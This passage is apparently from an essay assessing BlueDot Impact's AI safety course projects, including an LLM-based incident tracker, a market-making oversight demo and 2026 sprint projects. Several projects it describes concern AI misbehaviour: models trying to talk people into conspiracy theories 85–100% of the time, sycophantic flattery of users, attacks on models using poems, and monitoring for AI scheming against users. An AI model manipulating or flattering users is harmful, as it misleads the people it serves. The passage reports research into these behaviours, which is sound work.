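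In the second step, the model receives only the list of harms, because Mylius had found that commentary in the original reports led to wrong ratings. It also writes a short reason for every decision so that a person can trace mistakes. His spot checks suggested that the severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. A few ratings were much further off, in some cases because the reports lacked detail or were inconsistent. He asked readers to treat any trends as illustrative until he had tested the tool properly.

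The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a first attempt at such a test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents under five schemes, then settled their differences. The researchers compared eight language models' answers with the agreed ones. Under three of the schemes, several models matched the agreed answers at least as well as the two reviewers had matched each other. The models did worst on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less often than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the reviewers' level of agreement under all five schemes.

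The human level was low, however. The reviewers' agreement on severity scored only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The comparison also favours the models somewhat. The researchers scored the reviewers against each other, but scored the models against answers the reviewers had reached after discussion, which should be less erratic and so easier to match. They also refined the instructions on the same ten incidents they used for the final comparison. They plan a larger study, with some incidents held back to check the result.

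The tracker has nevertheless found an audience. The 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have both used its data on incident trends.

### How much did the course contribute?

Mylius's course project and the tracker share the idea of having a language model read more incident reports than people could. But the tracker doesn't do root cause analysis. Its causal categories record whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release. Those categories are enough to count accidents involving released systems, but not to find out that a developer skipped a test. Mylius seems to have kept the scalable part of his original idea and set aside root cause analysis, the hardest part.

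In early 2025, Mylius held a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he worked on applying a hazard-analysis method from systems engineering to advanced AI and published a tool for this. According to MIT FutureTech's page *Simon Mylius*, he also co-authored a paper on how confident one can be in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

He later became technical lead of the Loss of Control Observatory, a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute that searches public information for early signs of AI systems scheming against their users. He has also joined the OECD's expert group on AI incidents, according to OECD.AI's *Simon Mylius*, and co-founded Arcola AI, a company set up to detect emerging harms in real time.

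Simon Mylius's 2025 description of the tool doesn't mention BlueDot, and neither do his MIT FutureTech profile and the Future of Life Institute's page about him. On that page, he explains why he works on AI safety and points to his 13 years of engineering work on safety-critical hydrogen and high-voltage systems for vehicles, where methods like incident investigation are routine. So he probably didn't learn the central idea of his project from BlueDot.

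This omission is fairly weak evidence, since few people would list a part-time course next to a fellowship. The course did give him a reason to write the idea down and publish it while he was still leading an engineering team. Most likely, the tracker continued a line of thought he first worked out in public on the course. He may well have created the tracker without the course, perhaps somewhat later.

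### A market made of two models

A more technical project won the scalable oversight prize in the same round. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) built a small working version of a proposal for getting trustworthy answers from AI systems on questions that people can't easily check.

The proposal works like a prediction market with two AI models. If the question is whether a bridge design is safe, the first model predicts what a human judge will conclude after hearing all the arguments, and might start with an 80% chance of yes. The second model looks for information that will change this prediction. If it points out a mistake in the load calculations, the first model might lower its estimate to 30%. They continue until the second model can find nothing more that changes the estimate, much as a price settles when traders have no more news. In the full version,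 training rewards the first model for predicting the judge accurately and the second for changing the prediction.

Holmes showed that freely available language models could play both parts. But the project did not include the training, so the models did not get any better at them. This leaves open the important question of whether a model rewarded for changing predictions would learn to find real mistakes or to produce misleading arguments that work on people, which only training would reveal. Holmes accepts that the notebook "falls short of evaluating the effectiveness of the proposal" and lists further work.

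In the prize announcement, BlueDot had said that the winner would make "a significant contribution to the scalable oversight field". A toy version with the learning left out falls some way short of that, but it follows Jones's advice to get the simplest version working first. Giving the prize to a more ambitious but unfinished project would have undermined that advice.

### Projects outside the technical prizes

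BlueDot also called Dev's *Can We Rely on Model-Written Evals for AI…* "one of the top submissions" of the March round but gave it no prize, probably because it fitted neither of the round's two technical research categories. The project examined the use of one language model to write the questions that test another. Researchers often do this because it is far cheaper than paying people, but a badly written question can make a harmless model look dangerous or a dangerous one look harmless.

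Governance participants won prizes for very different kinds of work, such as Cucerzan's legal template and Abecassis's board game. What projects like these contribute to the field depends largely on whether lawmakers borrow from the template or people play the game. Judges could at least run the code in Holmes's notebook, but they can't tell from a submission whether anyone will use a template or a game, so a prize for this kind of work is partly a bet on what the author will do next.

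### The rise from 5% to 37%

BlueDot's best-known evidence about careers comes from an earlier course. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024) reported that the share of 2022 participants working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 37%. It was published on 21 June 2024, two days after the projects by Mylius and Holmes, so a reader could easily connect the increase with those projects.

The organisers had offered places to 342 of 450 applicants. From the application forms, BlueDot estimated that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. It then searched for each person online and ran a survey in January 2024, and concluded that 123 were now doing so more or less full-time. (That is 36% of 342, so the published figure is very slightly too high.)

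Most of this rise would probably have happened anyway. Of the 105 people who had moved into the field, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to, and BlueDot claims only that the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot believes that most of them would not be working on AI safety without the course, though in its conclusion it claims this about all 20.

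Twenty people is about 6% of the participants, which is still a good result for a part-time course. At £440 a student, the round cost about £150,000, or roughly £7,500 for each of the twenty. But BlueDot had no comparison group, and people often end up in a different career from the one they planned, even without a course. BlueDot could have checked what happened to the 108 applicants it turned down. The organisers presumably thought them less promising, so the comparison would have been imperfect, but much better than none.

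None of this is evidence for the 2024 project phase. The 2022 curriculum ended with Ngo's loosely structured ten-hour project, which the organisers did little to support, and they often didn't know who had attended each session. So BlueDot can't compare the careers of people who did a project with those of people who didn't. It attributes the result to the whole course, which was mostly reading and discussion.

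In its reviews of the 2024 rounds, BlueDot counted submissions and high-quality projects instead of careers. Jones explained in October 2024 that a course's impact is very difficult to measure directly. Even if BlueDot knew how much good its graduates were doing and how much of it was due to the course, he said, changes would be slow to appear because many graduates need further training before they can achieve much. He mentioned an internal project to get closer to measuring real impact.

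The delay is less of a problem now that more than two years have passed since the March 2024 round. BlueDot surveyed its 2022 participants about two years after their course, and the same survey of the March 2024 participants would show how many work on AI safety and whether those who submitted projects are more likely to. Because the people who finish projects are also the keenest, a higher rate among them would be only weak evidence that the projects helped, but finding no difference would suggest that the projects had little effect on careers.

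### The project course in 2026

By January 2026 the project phase had become a separate course, the Technical AI Safety Project Sprint. It lasts five weeks and is for engineers and people early in a research career. According to the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint May 2026* (2026), a listing of AI safety events, each participant works with an AI safety expert, has regular check-ins and publishes a write-up. In spring 2026, BlueDot also paid for facilitators to run the course outside its own online groups, with an AI safety group in Buenos Aires.

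The biggest change from 2024 is the expert mentor, and one project suggests how a mentor can help. Mutalib Begmuratov (2026), in *Reproducing FAR.AI's Study on LLMs' Persuasion Attempts at Harmful Topics*, had planned to repeat a study that used poems to attack language models, but the paper left out too much detail. After talking to the mentor, Begmuratov switched to testing whether models will try to talk people into conspiracy theories. The four models tested tried to do so 85–100% of the time, in line with FAR.AI's original study. In BlueDot's 2024 experiment, one round of written comments from staff had no detectable effect. Mentors offer a different kind of help because they are still available if a plan fails, but BlueDot hasn't tested their effect in the same way.

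The course also has a new answer to the trouble participants had with code in 2024. In *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, Sam Dower (2026) advises participants to let AI write all their code. Dower says they have about 30 hours and should spend that time choosing experiments and interpreting the results. This makes sense for people who want to learn research, and it removes much of the disadvantage beginners had in June 2024.

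Dower's method for catching errors is less convincing. He tells participants to ask the model that wrote the code for a summary and to keep questioning it until they are confident. But if the code is based on a misunderstanding of the experiment, the model may well repeat that misunderstanding when describing the code. Running the code on a small case with a known answer would be safer.

The best projects from January 2026 report more complete results than the prize-winning notebook of 2024. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Alexis Wang (2026) examined a test of whether language models flatter their users. The test gives a model a real moral dispute from an online forum, along with a version rewritten from the other person's point of view. A model that sides with the narrator both times counts as sycophantic. Wang found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important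 details, and that excluding the poor rewrites lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points. Dev had raised a similar problem in 2024, and other researchers can use Wang's result.

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* (2026), Zahraa Al Sahili trained a small model to refuse harmful requests in five languages. On one benchmark, the model responded safely 37% of the time before training and 66% after training on English examples alone. Translating the requests in the training examples raised this to about 81%, and also translating the model's written reasoning raised it to about 83%. Nearly all of the improvement over English-only training came from translating the requests, although Al Sahili emphasises the translated reasoning.

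BlueDot chose to show these projects, as it did the 2024 prize winners, so we can't tell from them whether the typical project has improved. The participants may also be stronger, now that people sign up specifically for a technical project.

BlueDot no longer offers the variety of projects it did in 2024. The projects listed in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) are all technical, so a board game or a template for AI law would not fit the course. The governance course, which now takes six days or six weeks, has no project phase, so anyone who wanted to do a project like Abecassis's would have to do it without a cohort or a deadline.

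BlueDot also seems to have dropped the cash prizes. It now marks the best work as an "Outstanding Submission" or a "Top Submission" and mentions no money. The summary of one project, by Tristan von Busch, uses the word "prize", but the project's introduction has "Sprint" in the same place, so "prize" may be left over from an older template. BlueDot still covers costs. Its *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* offers most participants $50–100 for first experiments and up to $500 once the results look promising.

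Participants with the top projects present them at an online demo day. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Demo Day* describes talks of two or three minutes each, after which the audience splits into small groups to question the presenters whose work interests them most. This resembles the small-group talks that BlueDot dropped in March 2024 because they were too hard to run on Zoom. The demo day is also on Zoom, but BlueDot has far fewer groups to organise because only the top projects are presented.
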